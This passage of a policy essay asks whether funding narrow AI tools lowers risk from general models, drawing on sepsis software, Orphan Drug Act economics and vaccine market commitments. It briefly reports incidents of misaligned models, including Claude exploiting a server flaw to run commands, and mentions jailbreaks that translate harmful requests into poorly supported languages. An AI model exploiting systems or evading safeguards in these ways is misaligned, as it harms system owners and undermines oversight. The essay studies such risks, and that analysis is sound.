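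They concede that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, so the failures above do not refute their argument, which is that people can find and measure such failures. The sepsis program supports this, since outside researchers could compare its scores with what happened to the patients and report how often it was wrong. No comparable figure exists for general models that summarise intelligence reports.

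But the program's history also shows several gaps in the argument. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the original version, and outside studies in several health systems found it inadequate. According to Wong and colleagues, hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Relins and Birks expect that because narrow AI is hard to build, there will be few enough deployments for regulators and auditors to keep up with. That expectation fails when one company already supplies the records software for hundreds of hospitals and can offer all of them the same model.

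Findings about the revised sepsis program carried over badly between sites, although Relins and Birks also say that findings about a narrow tool do carry over. The score threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100, even though each had tuned the program on its own past patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients if it was too high, or get far too many alerts if it was too low.

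A program's measured accuracy also depends on how its predictions are evaluated. A common measure, the AUC, is the probability that the program scores a random case higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 when it evaluated the revised program once per hospital stay. Evaluating each prediction separately lowered the AUC to 0.62, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The program produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the second figure may be closer to a nurse's experience of it, but a hospital that had seen only the first might well have bought the program.

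Evaluators can measure how well predictive policing software forecasts recorded crime, but the records are a flawed measure of actual crime because they depend partly on where police have patrolled. A program could score well by sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. Nobody could have foreseen the danger of the drug-design software from its error rate, because the danger came from a change of purpose. A more accurate toxicity model is more useful both to a chemist who wants safe medicines and to one who wants poisons.

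Relins and Birks may also draw the line between narrow and general tools in the wrong place, because they treat any product built on a general model as general, however narrow its job. If a police force allows a general model to answer only "urgent" or "not urgent", evaluators can count its errors on a thousand labelled reports just as they would for a purpose-built classifier. This mostly removes the worry that accuracy can't be measured, though other worries remain, such as hidden bias and unannounced changes when the supplier updates the model. Conversely, a purpose-built captioner can invent a fluent sentence that its user has no way to check. The form of the output seems to matter at least as much as the kind of model that produces it.

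A bounded task gives evaluators a useful opportunity to test a tool, but they have often missed it. Testing protects people only if it happens where the tool will run and before staff depend on it. Even then, it does little against deliberate misuse.

### Replacing general systems in use

Better-funded narrow tools might reduce the danger from general systems by taking over some of their work. If a use carries an expected harm of h_G with a general system and h_N with a narrow tool, moving q uses to the narrow tool prevents q·(h_G − h_N) of expected harm. For the reduction to be large, the tool has to exist, buyers have to prefer it, it has to be safer at that particular job, and the general system has to have been doing significant harm in that job.

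The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose nine-tenths of the uses of general systems account for 1 percent of the expected harm, because most of the danger comes from a few uses, such as agents with access to important computer systems. If harmless narrow tools replaced general systems in half of those low-risk uses, the expected harm would fall by only 0.5 percent.

Relins and Birks recommend a narrow tool wherever one is viable, but they expect that in many cases none will be, because the training data is unavailable, the task is too new or development costs too much. More funding could help cover development costs and sometimes help obtain the data. The resulting tools could bring worthwhile gains in everyday safety. For example, a police force could use a tested classifier to sort incoming reports, and a hospital could replace a chatbot's estimate with a validated score.

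Narrow tools would not have prevented the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, because those happened in the company's own tests and internal work, where customers' choice of tools would have made no difference. The same is true of any danger that arises while a laboratory is developing an unreleased model.

### Weakening the commercial case

Narrow tools could also take enough revenue from the laboratories that investors put less money into general systems. This would lower the risk only if the lost sales were large, sales to other customers did not replace them, and investors cared more about current sales than about what a future system might earn. The laboratories would then have to respond by slowing development, without cutting safety work first.

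AI-Media, a captioning company, brings in less than 0.2 percent as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so even hundreds of successful firms its size would make only a modest difference. Programming brings in far more, but customers in that field want an agent that does the whole job.

If investors are paying for a chance to own the first system that can do almost any job, the loss of some transcription customers will hardly affect them. Financial pressure also may not make a laboratory more careful. Benton argues that competition already pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, cutting firms' resources can increase the danger when there are few firms.

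Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. Cases where competition from a narrow product led a laboratory to slow down are hard to find.

A subsidy could even help the laboratories. In the earlier captioning example, $500,000 of the firm's $900,000 in sales went to the supplier of the general model. If that product existed only because of a grant, the grant would have given the supplier a new customer. Only a tool that runs on its own model, or on one that is free to download, avoids this.

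### Building defences first

The remaining possibility is to leave general systems as they are and make the world harder to damage. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader version of this idea, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. The order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the total amount of progress, because a vaccine that exists before an outbreak saves more lives than the same vaccine a year later.

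In their work on differential technology development, Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) sort protective technologies by how they work. Some make a dangerous technology safer, as a filter on a chatbot does. Some limit the damage it can do, as vaccines and software that finds security flaws do. Others are safer substitutes for it, such as a narrow tool used instead of a general system.

A defensive tool lowers the risk only if it helps defenders more than attackers and reaches them in time. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on hospital computers and 2 percent succeed, causing 20 break-ins. If AI doubles the number of attempts, a tool that halves the success rate only brings the number of break-ins back to 20. If only half of the hospitals install it, and attackers spread their attempts evenly, there will be 30 break-ins.

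Biosecurity provides some direct evidence that narrow tools can both create a risk and reduce it. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software, a narrow tool, to spot dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that AI protein-design programs, which are also narrow, could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that the screening software often missed. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on an update. The updated software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

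Filters inside general systems do a similar job. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has strong biological safeguards because its trials had concerning results, and that it has blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. This is the company's account of its own safeguards, and it does not show how many attempts got through.

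The argument for software tools is that careless code gives both criminals and misbehaving agents a way in. In one group of incidents in Anthropic's October account, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. A tool that found such flaws would have let the server's owner close that route, whatever the model was trying to do. Proof checkers can go further and confirm that a program has a stated property.

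The search for break-ins suggests that narrow and general systems may work best together. The initial scan simply looked for web addresses, and it filtered out about 98 percent of the transcripts. Claude then read the rest and judged what had happened in them, which the scan could not do.

Getting tools into use may be a bigger problem than inventing them. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis program three years after the company released an improved one. If hospitals are that slow to switch to a better tool from the same supplier, a grant for inventing security software may achieve little unless it also pays for installation.

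Defence is still the most promising of these routes, because it does not require anyone to stop using or building general systems. It is also the narrowest, because it is a reason to fund screening, vaccines and software checking, but not captions or route planners. It would not protect people from every danger, such as an AI that gained influence by persuading people, without breaking into anything.

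### When tools speed up general systems

Narrow tools can provide AI labs with data as well as revenue. In 2024 The New York Times reported that OpenAI had used Whisper, a speech-recognition tool, to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos and had trained GPT-4 on the text. A tool that poses very little risk itself therefore helped build one of the most capable general models of its time.

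Proof checkers can have the same effect. AlphaProof learned from each proof that its checker accepted, and a laboratory can train a general model in a similar way, since the checker gives a reliable training signal at almost no cost. The tools that let people verify an AI's work also let developers train the next AI on harder problems. Narrow tools also increase demand for general agents, because an agent is worth more to customers if it can use good weather forecasts, protein predictions and test programs.

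The size of these effects depends on the tool. Laboratories can learn almost nothing from a sepsis predictor trained on private hospital records, and little from a DNA-screening program. They can learn a great deal from transcription models and proof checkers, which are also among the narrow tools that laboratories already have the strongest reasons to fund on their own.

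## What orphan drug laws achieved

Clinical trials cost about as much for a rare disease as for a common one, so companies that develop drugs for rare diseases, like the maker of a captioning tool for a small language, have few customers to cover their costs. The United States passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983 to encourage the development of these drugs, Japan passed a similar law in 1993, and the European Union followed in 2000. Economists can now estimate how much drug development the US incentives caused and examine what companies did to qualify for them.

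In the decade before the Orphan Drug Act, companies brought only 10 drugs for rare diseases to the US market. Since 1962 they had had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, which made small markets harder to serve. The economist Wesley Yin writes in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (2006) that some companies already had promising drugs but did not develop them, because they couldn't patent them or because the trials would cost more than sales could repay.

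### What the US law offers

A company first asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to designate its product as an orphan drug, often years before it is ready for sale. Designation makes the company eligible for several incentives.

| Incentive | How it works | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Takes part of the cost of clinical trials off the company's tax bill: 50 percent at first, 25 percent since the 2017 tax law | Push |
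| Grants | Pay for some research on rare diseases | Push |
| Fee waiver | Removes the fee for reviewing a new drug, which the FDA puts at almost $3 million | Push |
| Exclusivity | Keeps competitors from selling the same drug for the same use for seven years after approval | Pull |

Congress first defined a rare disease as one for which a company could not reasonably expect US sales to repay the cost of a drug. That matched the economic problem, but companies found it hard to prove that a drug would be unprofitable, and the law had little effect. In 1984 Congress added a simpler test, a limit of 200,000 US patients. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) quotes a government inspector's description of the limit as "an arbitrary ceiling", based on estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. The limit is easy to check but doesn't account for price, so a drug for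 150,000 patients passes the test even if it sells for $100,000 a year, while a cheap drug for 250,000 patients fails it.

Exclusivity gives only narrow protection. A competitor can still sell a different drug for the same disease, or a clinically superior version of the same drug. The seven years also run at the same time as any patents, so they add no protection if the patents last longer. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues (2008) estimated that exclusivity added only 0.8 years of protection on average.

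The average may have fallen since. Bagley and colleagues cite a study in which exclusivity outlasted the patents on 50 percent of the orphan drugs approved between 1985 and 1994, but only 18 percent of those approved between 2005 and 2014. They add that some of the newer patents may be too weak to keep competitors out, in which case exclusivity would still matter. Exclusivity is worth most for an old compound that nobody can patent.

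A law signed in February 2026 settled a long dispute by limiting orphan drug exclusivity to the approved use, rather than the whole disease. The FDA had approved one company's amifampridine for adults with a rare muscle-weakness disorder and another company's for patients aged 6 to 17, but in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the first company's exclusivity covered the whole disease. As Cooley's *Better Late Than Never?* (2026) explains, a second company can now earn its own exclusivity by testing the drug in patients whom the first company left out.

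### How much the law increased research

Orphan drugs are now a large part of the industry. By the end of 2022, the FDA had granted 6,353 designations and approved 693 orphan drugs for 1,108 uses, according to *Trends, lag and characteristics of rare disease drug approval*. In 2025, half of the 46 novel drugs in the FDA's yearly count had an orphan designation. The European Medicines Agency's *Orphan Medicinal Product Designation Overview 2020-2025* reports smaller totals, with 3,175 designations and 278 initial authorisations since 2000.

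These totals don't show how many of the drugs exist because of the law, since drug research of all kinds grew over the same period. Yin's study tries to separate the law's effect from that general growth. It starts from a list of 1,177 uncommon diseases that the National Organization for Rare Disorders, a patient charity, published soon after the Act. The list has hardly changed since, so it leaves out disease categories that companies defined later to qualify under the law. Of the listed diseases, 1,023 had fewer than 200,000 patients throughout the study period, 148 always had more, and six grew past that number.

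Yin used two trade directories of drugs in development to count the new clinical trials for each disease each year from 1981 to 1994. New trials are a better measure than approvals because they reflect what companies think of a market at the time, whereas an approval results from decisions made many years earlier.

The 148 more common diseases served as the comparison group. They did not qualify for the incentives but were subject to the same general changes in science and finance. In simplified form, the model is

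expected trials = exp(aᵢ + bₜ + β·Rᵢ·Pₜ)

where aᵢ is the usual level of research on disease i and bₜ captures whatever affected all the diseases in year t. Rᵢ is 1 for a rare disease and 0 otherwise, and Pₜ is 1 from 1984 onwards, when the 200,000-patient test took effect. The coefficient β therefore measures the extra growth in trials for rare diseases.

In the raw counts, new trials for rare diseases rose from about 11 a year in 1981–1983 to 72 a year in 1984–1994, or 6.4 times as many. In the comparison group, the average rose from 19 to 70, or 3.6 times as many. Dividing 6.4 by 3.6 gives about 1.8, so there were roughly 80 percent more rare-disease trials than there would have been at the comparison group's growth rate. Yin's own estimate is 68 percent.

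That estimate is imprecise because the three years before 1984 contain only 34 trials for rare diseases. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 2 to 180 percent. Another statistical model in the same paper gives 40 percent, with a range that includes zero. The estimate would also be too high if companies moved research from more common diseases to rare ones, because that would reduce growth in the comparison group.

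The effect differed between larger and smaller rare diseases. The table converts Yin's coefficients into percentage increases over what the comparison group predicts.

| Period | Diseases with under 100,000 patients | Diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1986 | 167% | 350% |
| 1987–1989 | 41%, not statistically significant | 211% |
| 1990–1994 | 40%, not statistically significant | 221% |

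Companies seem to have responded to the Act by testing drugs they had already invented. For the rarest diseases, they did little new work once they had tested those drugs. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008), the published version of this research, likewise finds a lasting increase in new trials for the more common rare diseases, but only a one-time addition to the stock of drugs for the rarest.

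The contrast between the two groups is less certain than the table suggests. Only nine diseases had between 100,000 and 200,000 patients, and a statistical test in the 2006 version could not rule out an equal effect in both groups. These nine diseases also started with about ten times as many trials each as the rarer ones, so the same percentage increase represents more extra trials per disease. Applying the effects to trial rates from before the Act, Yin estimates about 117 extra trials for the 1,014 rarer diseases and 36 for the nine more common ones. That is about one extra trial for every nine of the rarer diseases, compared with four for each of the more common ones.

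Most of the 1,023 rare diseases on the list gained nothing directly. Only 226 had any new trial from 1984 to 1994.

### Why a tax credit does little for the smallest markets

A tax credit lowers the cost of developing a drug without adding to its sales. Suppose a drug costs $90 million to develop and two-thirds of that goes to clinical trials (about the share Yin gives). A 50 percent credit on trial costs saves the company $30 million, and a 25 percent credit saves $15 million. Whether the company develops the drug still depends on how much it expects to earn after production costs.

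| Expected earnings | No credit (cost $90m) | 50% credit (cost $60m) | 25% credit (cost $75m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Develops | Develops | Develops |
| $70 million | Does not | Develops | Does not |
| $20 million | Does not | Does not | Does not |

The credit changes the decision only for the $70 million drug. The company would have developed the $100 million drug anyway, so the public pays $30 million and gets nothing extra. The $20 million drug would still lose $10 million even if the government paid for all its trials. Exclusivity also adds little for the $20 million drug, because its value is proportional to sales. If it raised earnings by a tenth, that drug would earn $22 million.

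Yin's model expresses this as a minimum number of patients. Let θ be the number of people with a disease, F the fixed cost of a drug that meets the FDA's standards, and t a measure of how differently patients respond to the same drug. The disease can then support

N = √(tθ/F)

competing drugs. If N is below 1, no company can cover its costs, so a disease needs at least F/t patients to get a drug. A credit that cuts the fixed cost by a third also cuts this minimum by a third. Diseases just below the old minimum can now support a drug, but those far below it cannot.

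Other studies, several of them cited by Bagley and colleagues, confirm that drug development follows expected sales. Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used changes in the ages of the US population, which enlarge the market for some kinds of drug independently of scientific progress, and found that more new drugs appeared where the market had grown. Finkelstein (2004) studied policies that raised demand for certain vaccines and found that clinical trials of those vaccines increased. Neither study is about rare diseases, but both support the mechanism in Yin's model. Lichtenberg and Waldfogel (2003), whose results Yin summarises, studied the Act and found that the variety of available drugs grew more for rare diseases than for others.

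Drug developers have not entirely neglected the smallest markets. In the EU, 43 percent of orphan authorisations are for conditions that affect fewer than one person in 10,000, according to the EMA. But there are thousands of such conditions, so most of them can still lack a drug. In the United States, only about 5 percent of known rare diseases had an approved orphan drug by the end of 2022.

Halving the US tax credit should have affected drugs like the $70 million one most. Designations reached a record 486 in 2017, the year Congress passed the cut, but yearly totals are not a reliable measure of the cut's effect because drugs take a long time to develop and prices were also changing.

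The six diseases that grew past 200,000 patients, including AIDS, provide better evidence of what happens when incentives disappear. After these diseases lost orphan status, new trials for them fell by about 30 percent compared with trials for the larger rare diseases. The sample is small, and companies lost every incentive for these diseases, whereas the 2017 law only reduced the credit.

### Cutting common diseases into rare ones

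Companies could also meet the patient limit by defining a disease more narrowly. By June 2003 the FDA had made 1,228 orphan designations, and only 60 percent were for diseases on the charity's list. The other 496 were for subdivisions of listed diseases, such as an advanced stage, a genetic type or patients whom earlier treatment had failed. Of these, 286 covered parts of diseases too common to qualify as a whole. Parkinson's disease, for example, is far too common to count as rare, but Titan Pharmaceuticals obtained a designation for Spheramine as a treatment for its late stages.

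Subdividing a disease can be medically sound, since some drugs work only in patients with a particular mutation. Yin uses "balkanization" for a different practice, in which a company expects its drug to help a large group but seeks approval for only a small part of that group. The company collects the tax credit and relies on doctors to prescribe the drug "off-label", for uses the FDA has not approved. Doctors may do this, but companies may not advertise such uses.

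The advertising ban makes balkanization less profitable as the number of patients outside the approved group grows. Suppose the tax credit is worth $30 million, the company could earn $1,000 from each patient, and the ban costs it a quarter of the earnings from patients outside the approved group. If the disease has 300,000 patients and the company seeks approval for 200,000, it loses $25 million on the other 100,000, which is less than the credit. If the disease has a million patients, the company loses $200 million on the other 800,000 and would do better to seek approval for everyone. Balkanization should therefore be most common in diseases slightly above the limit, and companies have no reason to do it below the limit, where the whole disease already qualifies.

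Yin's data mostly fit this prediction. The share of trials aimed at qualifying subdivisions rose sharply for diseases with around 200,000 patients and fell steadily for those with more than 500,000. When diseases grew past the limit, trials for the whole disease fell, but trials for qualifying subdivisions nearly quadrupled compared with those for similar rare diseases. But only three of the six diseases had any subdivision trials. A broader comparison of rare and more common diseases found no significant difference in how much subdivision increased after the Act.

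Doctors prescribed drugs approved for part of a common disease about three times as often as drugs approved for a traditional rare disease with the same number of patients. The drugs for parts of common diseases were also about 33 percentage points less likely to be new molecules, and 22 points less likely to get the faster FDA review meant for drugs that promise a marked improvement in treatment. Drugs for subdivisions of diseases that were already rare showed neither difference, which suggests that many of those subdivisions were genuine.

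Yin estimates that 25 percent of the trials attributed to the Act were balkanization. Ten percentage points of this were trials that companies would have run anyway under a broader label, and the other 15 were new trials for drugs with markets too large to justify the subsidy. Yin inferred the 25 percent figure from patterns across diseases, because nobody can observe which patients a company had in mind when it applied. More than two-fifths of it comes from the handful of diseases that grew past the limit.

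Yin estimates, by extrapolation, that 60 of the 240 new orphan drugs he credits to the Act resulted from balkanization and another 60 from better treatments for real subgroups of patients. He proposes charging a company a fee once off-label sales of its orphan drug reach a set level, but notes that this would also discourage companies from finding valuable new uses for old drugs.

Dividing a disease into smaller patient groups has become easier since the period Yin studied. Doctors can now use genetic and other biological markers to identify the patients most likely to respond to a drug. Bagley and colleagues report that 16 percent of orphan approvals between 2009 and 2015 were for groups defined this way.

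### Prices, blockbusters and old products

The tax credit cost the US Treasury about $2.3 billion in 2017. Patients and insurers also pay more when exclusivity keeps prices high, an amount that is harder to measure because most orphan drugs also have patents. In a large insurance database that Bagley and colleagues analysed, orphan drugs' share of spending on brand-name drugs rose from 7.3 percent in 1995 to 2005 to 20.6 percent in 2006 to 2016.

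High prices can also last after legal protection ends. A generic drug maker has its own fixed costs and may not enter a market with a few thousand patients. Many newer orphan drugs are biologics, which are made from living cells and hard to copy. Bagley and colleagues therefore compare many rare-disease markets to natural monopolies, in which one seller faces little competition even without a patent.

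Some orphan drugs have sold very well. *The US Orphan Drug Act* (2010) found that at least 9 percent of the 352 orphan drugs approved by then had become blockbusters, a term that usually means yearly sales above $1 billion. Another 25 had sales of more than $100 million in 2008. Two-thirds of the blockbusters had orphan designations for two or more diseases, whereas about 70 percent of all designated products had only one.

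The incentives may still have been worthwhile when a drug becomes a blockbuster. The company may have faced a high risk of failure when it began, and a drug developed for one rare disease may turn out to help with others. But the US incentives do not shrink when a drug succeeds. The 2010 study recommends that companies repay the subsidy on profitable drugs but keep the seven years of exclusivity.

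The same study found at least 14 discontinued products that companies had brought back as orphan drugs. Such a relaunch can be useful if trials show that an old drug works against a new disease. The public benefits less if doctors already used the drug for that disease, because exclusivity may then raise its price.

About a third of orphan drugs were cancer treatments in 2010, and cancer treatments made up 38 percent of approvals by the end of 2022. Cancer suits the law well because doctors classify tumours by organ, stage and mutation, which produces many small groups of patients. Cancer research also receives a lot of public money, and insurers pay high prices for cancer drugs. Companies can therefore claim the incentives in a field where they already have other reasons to invest.

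The abuses are real, but they are not typical of everything the law has supported. Bagley and colleagues note that half of the orphan drugs approved in the United States were the first of their kind, a much higher proportion than among other drugs. One of their examples is ivacaftor, which greatly improves the lives of people with certain types of cystic fibrosis.

### The latest changes in the United States and Europe

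The newest US incentive mainly benefits drugs with high sales. Under a 2022 law, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, negotiates the prices of some expensive drugs that have no competition. The law exempted drugs with an orphan designation for only one rare disease. In July 2025 Congress extended the exemption to orphan drugs for several rare diseases. It also delayed the start of the waiting period before negotiation (7 years, or 11 for biologics) for orphan drugs until the FDA approves them for a common disease.

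The argument for the change is reasonable. Under the old rule, a company that sought a second orphan designation for a successful drug could lose the drug's exemption, so it had less reason to test the drug on another rare disease. But Medicare negotiates only over drugs that cost it more than $200 million, so the exemption makes no difference for most drugs with a few hundred patients.

KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025) cites an official estimate that the change will cost Medicare $8.8 billion over ten years. Its example is the cancer drug Keytruda, which the FDA first approved for melanoma in 2014 and for a common lung cancer 13 months later. Those 13 months no longer count, so the earliest date for a negotiated price moved from 2028 to 2029.

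Medicare and its patients spent $5.6 billion on Keytruda in 2023. If negotiation lowered the price by 22 percent, the average in Medicare's first round, delaying that cut by a year would be worth about $1.2 billion to the drug's maker at that level of spending. That is more than half of what the orphan tax credit cost for all drugs in 2017, and the maker had strong commercial reasons to develop Keytruda anyway.

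The EU has tried to target its incentives more closely at need. The European Parliament approved a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the reform enters into force on 23 December and most of its provisions apply from December 2028.

The old EU law gave every orphan drug ten years of exclusivity. CMS's *How the EU Pharma Package will reshape orphan drug regulation*, a law firm's summary of the text before its adoption, describes a cut to nine years for most orphan drugs and an increase to 11 for "breakthrough" ones. Barnes & Thornburg's *The EU Pharma Package* explains that a breakthrough drug must treat a condition that has no authorised product, among other requirements. That summary also explains that regulators will be able to review a competitor's application before exclusivity ends. They could not do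 so under the old law, so in practice a drug was protected for about 11 years.

A longer exclusivity period for the first treatment should reduce payments for drugs that add little to existing ones. But it will not do much for the rarest diseases, because two more years of very small sales are still worth very little.

### What would have happened without the laws

US approvals of orphan drugs rose from 10 in the decade before the Act to 274 between 2006 and 2015, but not all of that increase can be credited to the Act. Yin estimates that the law increased new trials for long-recognised rare diseases by 68 percent between 1984 and 1994. If so, it was responsible for 68 of every 168 such trials, or about 40 percent. The 95 percent range around that estimate implies a share of between 2 and 64 percent.

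No equally good estimate exists for recent decades, when both science and prices have changed. The FDA granted fewer than 100 orphan designations a year until scientists finished mapping the human genome in 2003, and it now grants several hundred. The incentives did not become more generous in 2003, so new knowledge of genes more likely explains the increase.

Higher prices can have the same effect as a subsidy. If insurers paid five times as much for the $20 million drug in the earlier example, it would earn $100 million and its maker would develop it without a tax credit. Bagley and colleagues argue that changes like this have weakened the case for the Act, since more of its benefits may now go to drugs that companies would have developed anyway. They show that prices and spending have risen but do not measure how many drugs would disappear without the incentives.

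The EU total is even harder to interpret because the US law was already 17 years old when Europe's began, and a company that develops a drug for American patients can also sell it in Europe. Some of the 278 European authorisations are therefore probably for drugs that were developed because of US incentives, or that would have been developed without either law.

Even the drugs that exist only because of the law may not all have been worth the cost. In The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25*, Frank Lichtenberg, an economist at Columbia University, said the law encouraged development but called that only "a minimum requirement" for success. He thought companies might have moved money away from common diseases, but doubted they had done so on a large scale. Yin found no measurable fall in trials for the more common diseases on his list.

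The law's effect is clearest for drugs that companies had invented before 1983 but left untested. Trials of these drugs for rare diseases more than doubled in 1984, while trials for the comparison group fell slightly. New science cannot explain the increase, because the drugs already existed.

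## Which incentives could work for narrow AI tools

The Orphan Drug Act brought untested drugs into trials, and narrow AI has a similar backlog. Nobody has adapted freely available speech models to most small languages, and hospitals hold scans of rare diseases that nobody has turned into training data. But the Act relied on features of the drug market that most software markets lack.

### What carries over from drugs

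| Feature | Orphan drugs | Most narrow AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | The FDA must approve each drug | No agency reviews the product before sale |
| Who qualifies | Up to 200,000 patients with a diagnosis | Users whom nobody counts |
| Largest cost | Clinical trials | Data, engineering and upkeep, which get cheaper as developers reuse models |
| Imitation | The FDA refuses the same drug for the same use for seven years | A rival can train a different model to do the same job |
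| Main substitute | Another drug, after years of trials | The next version of a general model, perhaps within months |

Of the incentives used for drugs, exclusivity transfers worst to narrow AI tools. A drug is a particular substance, so the FDA can recognise a copy and keep it off the market by refusing approval. But two captioning models can produce the same captions with entirely different parameters. Protecting one model's exact parameters would therefore not stop competitors from offering the same captions, while protecting all captioning in Welsh would shut out better tools and general models that can caption Welsh.

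The patient limit would also be much easier to get around if it were adapted to software. A drug company that wants orphan status for part of a common disease has to run trials in those patients, while a software company would need only a new name and a paragraph of instructions to a general model. The developer of a general assistant could register it as 50 narrow tools, such as one for summarising leases and another for drafting complaints, and collect 50 grants of $100,000 for a few days' work. Paying only for costs specific to the task, such as recordings in a particular language or a trial in a particular hospital, would remove most of the reward for relabelling.

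Paying part of the fixed cost could still work where the market is too small to cover it. It works best where someone can count the people in need, such as the speakers of a language. Diagnostic software for rare diseases is the closest match to drugs, because it often needs a regulator's approval, has a countable group of patients and requires clinical studies. Even there, a general model might do the same job before the developer has recovered its costs.

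### Lowering the cost of development

A tax credit would do little for the least profitable tools, just as it did little for the rarest diseases. The $2 million captioning tool, with sales of $900,000, would need a 55 percent credit to break even, while the version that adapts an existing model makes a profit without one. New toolmakers also tend to lose money, so a credit helps them little unless the government pays it in cash. And since the same engineers often work on several products, a company could assign their time to whichever product qualifies.

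Grants can reach developers before they run out of money, and there is good evidence that small ones help. Howell (2017), which Acemoglu cites, used the rankings of applicants for US Department of Energy grants to compare similar firms that did and did not get one. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, apparently because it paid for a prototype. Acemoglu also cites research on the US Defense Department, whose traditional research contracts became less effective over time, while more open-ended support for new areas produced more successful innovations. A grant programme for narrow tools would therefore do better to describe the need and let applicants choose the method.

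A shared dataset lowers costs for every developer. For small languages, the main expense is labour. Ten people spent a month correcting automatic transcripts of Bambara, a language of Mali, in a project described in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025). Each hour of speech took 36 hours of work, or about 30 under supervision in an office with reliable power. Professional transcription of English usually takes three to six hours. All the transcribers who answered a survey had degrees, but most had studied written Bambara for less than three years because Malian schools teach in French.

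The amount of recorded speech needed to build a speech recogniser for a language is less certain. Muchai, Chege and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages*, suggest 150 to 200 hours as a first target for one common type of model, whose error rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points between 150 and 450 hours. Bartley and Ragni (2025), in *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary*, used just 40 minutes of recorded pronunciations to build a recogniser for Manx, which has about 2,200 speakers. It got fewer than half of the words wrong. That is too inaccurate for captions but might help someone search an archive.

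Contractors paid per hour of recorded speech have a reason to pad the collection with repetitive or computer-generated recordings. Diarra and colleagues cite an estimate that synthetic speech in some African languages costs less than 1 percent as much as human speech, and other research that finds it far less useful for training. Spot checks can catch some of this padding. Relabelling is not a problem, because a recording of Bambara is useful for training any kind of model. Better data may also make general models safer. CEPA's *AI Has a Language Problem* describes research in which people got past chatbots' safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages the models handled poorly.

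### Paying for results

A prize goes to whoever reaches a goal, so the funder doesn't have to guess which team will succeed. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a narrow AI system, a vehicle that could drive itself across a desert course. The best entry covered less than eight miles. The next year the prize was $2 million, and five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The leader of the winning team later started the Google project that became Waymo. Nobody knows how much of this would have happened without the prizes, and entrants had to find their own money first, which favours teams with rich backers. Competitors can also tune a system to the test and neglect everything else that users need.

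An advance market commitment ties the reward to sales. Before a product is on the market, donors promise to top up what buyers pay for it, and the supplier agrees to keep the price low. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviews the pilot, which was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization estimated was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts with a ceiling of $3.50 a dose, and each company's share of the fund depended on the capacity it promised. A company that committed to 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year could earn 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. If shares had not depended on capacity, a single supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected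 the whole fund.

Three pneumococcal vaccines bought under the commitment have reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than coverage of rotavirus vaccine did, which the same international alliance bought without a commitment. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the pilot, accept that this doesn't prove the commitment was cost-effective, because nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without it or at what price. One vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, and versions for poorer countries were in late trials.

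The pilot is therefore better evidence about building factories, which software doesn't need, than about inventing products. Another part of the reasoning applies more strongly to software. Once a company has paid for development, a powerful buyer can push the price down towards the cost of supplying one more unit, which for software is close to zero. A company that expects this will invest too little. A binding promise made in advance protects the company from this pressure.

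Kremer and colleagues warn that firms with nearly finished products will lobby for specifications that suit them and exclude their rivals. In AI, a supplier might press for a particular file format or a feature that only its model has.

### Sizing a guarantee for one small language

Suppose 15,000 people would use a captioning tool in their own language, and each would gain $60 from it over five years, for a total of $900,000. A company charging $18 per user would collect $270,000, which would not cover the costs below. A public buyer therefore offers a guaranteed payment for a tool that meets a set level of accuracy and is free to users.

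The company plans for 150 hours of speech. At the field rate for Bambara, transcription takes 5,400 hours of work, or about 70 working days for a team of ten. If this labour costs $10 an hour with supervision, transcription costs $54,000. If speakers and recording add $46,000 and engineering and testing add $300,000, the company spends $400,000 before it knows whether the tool will pass. Running the service for five years costs another $100,000.

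If p is the chance of passing, the company breaks even on average when p × (G − $100,000) equals $400,000. The smallest guarantee that works is therefore

G = $100,000 + $400,000 ÷ p

| Chance of meeting the target | Smallest guarantee |
|---|---|
| 90% | $544,000 |
| 80% | $600,000 |
| 65% | $715,000 |
| 50% | $900,000 |

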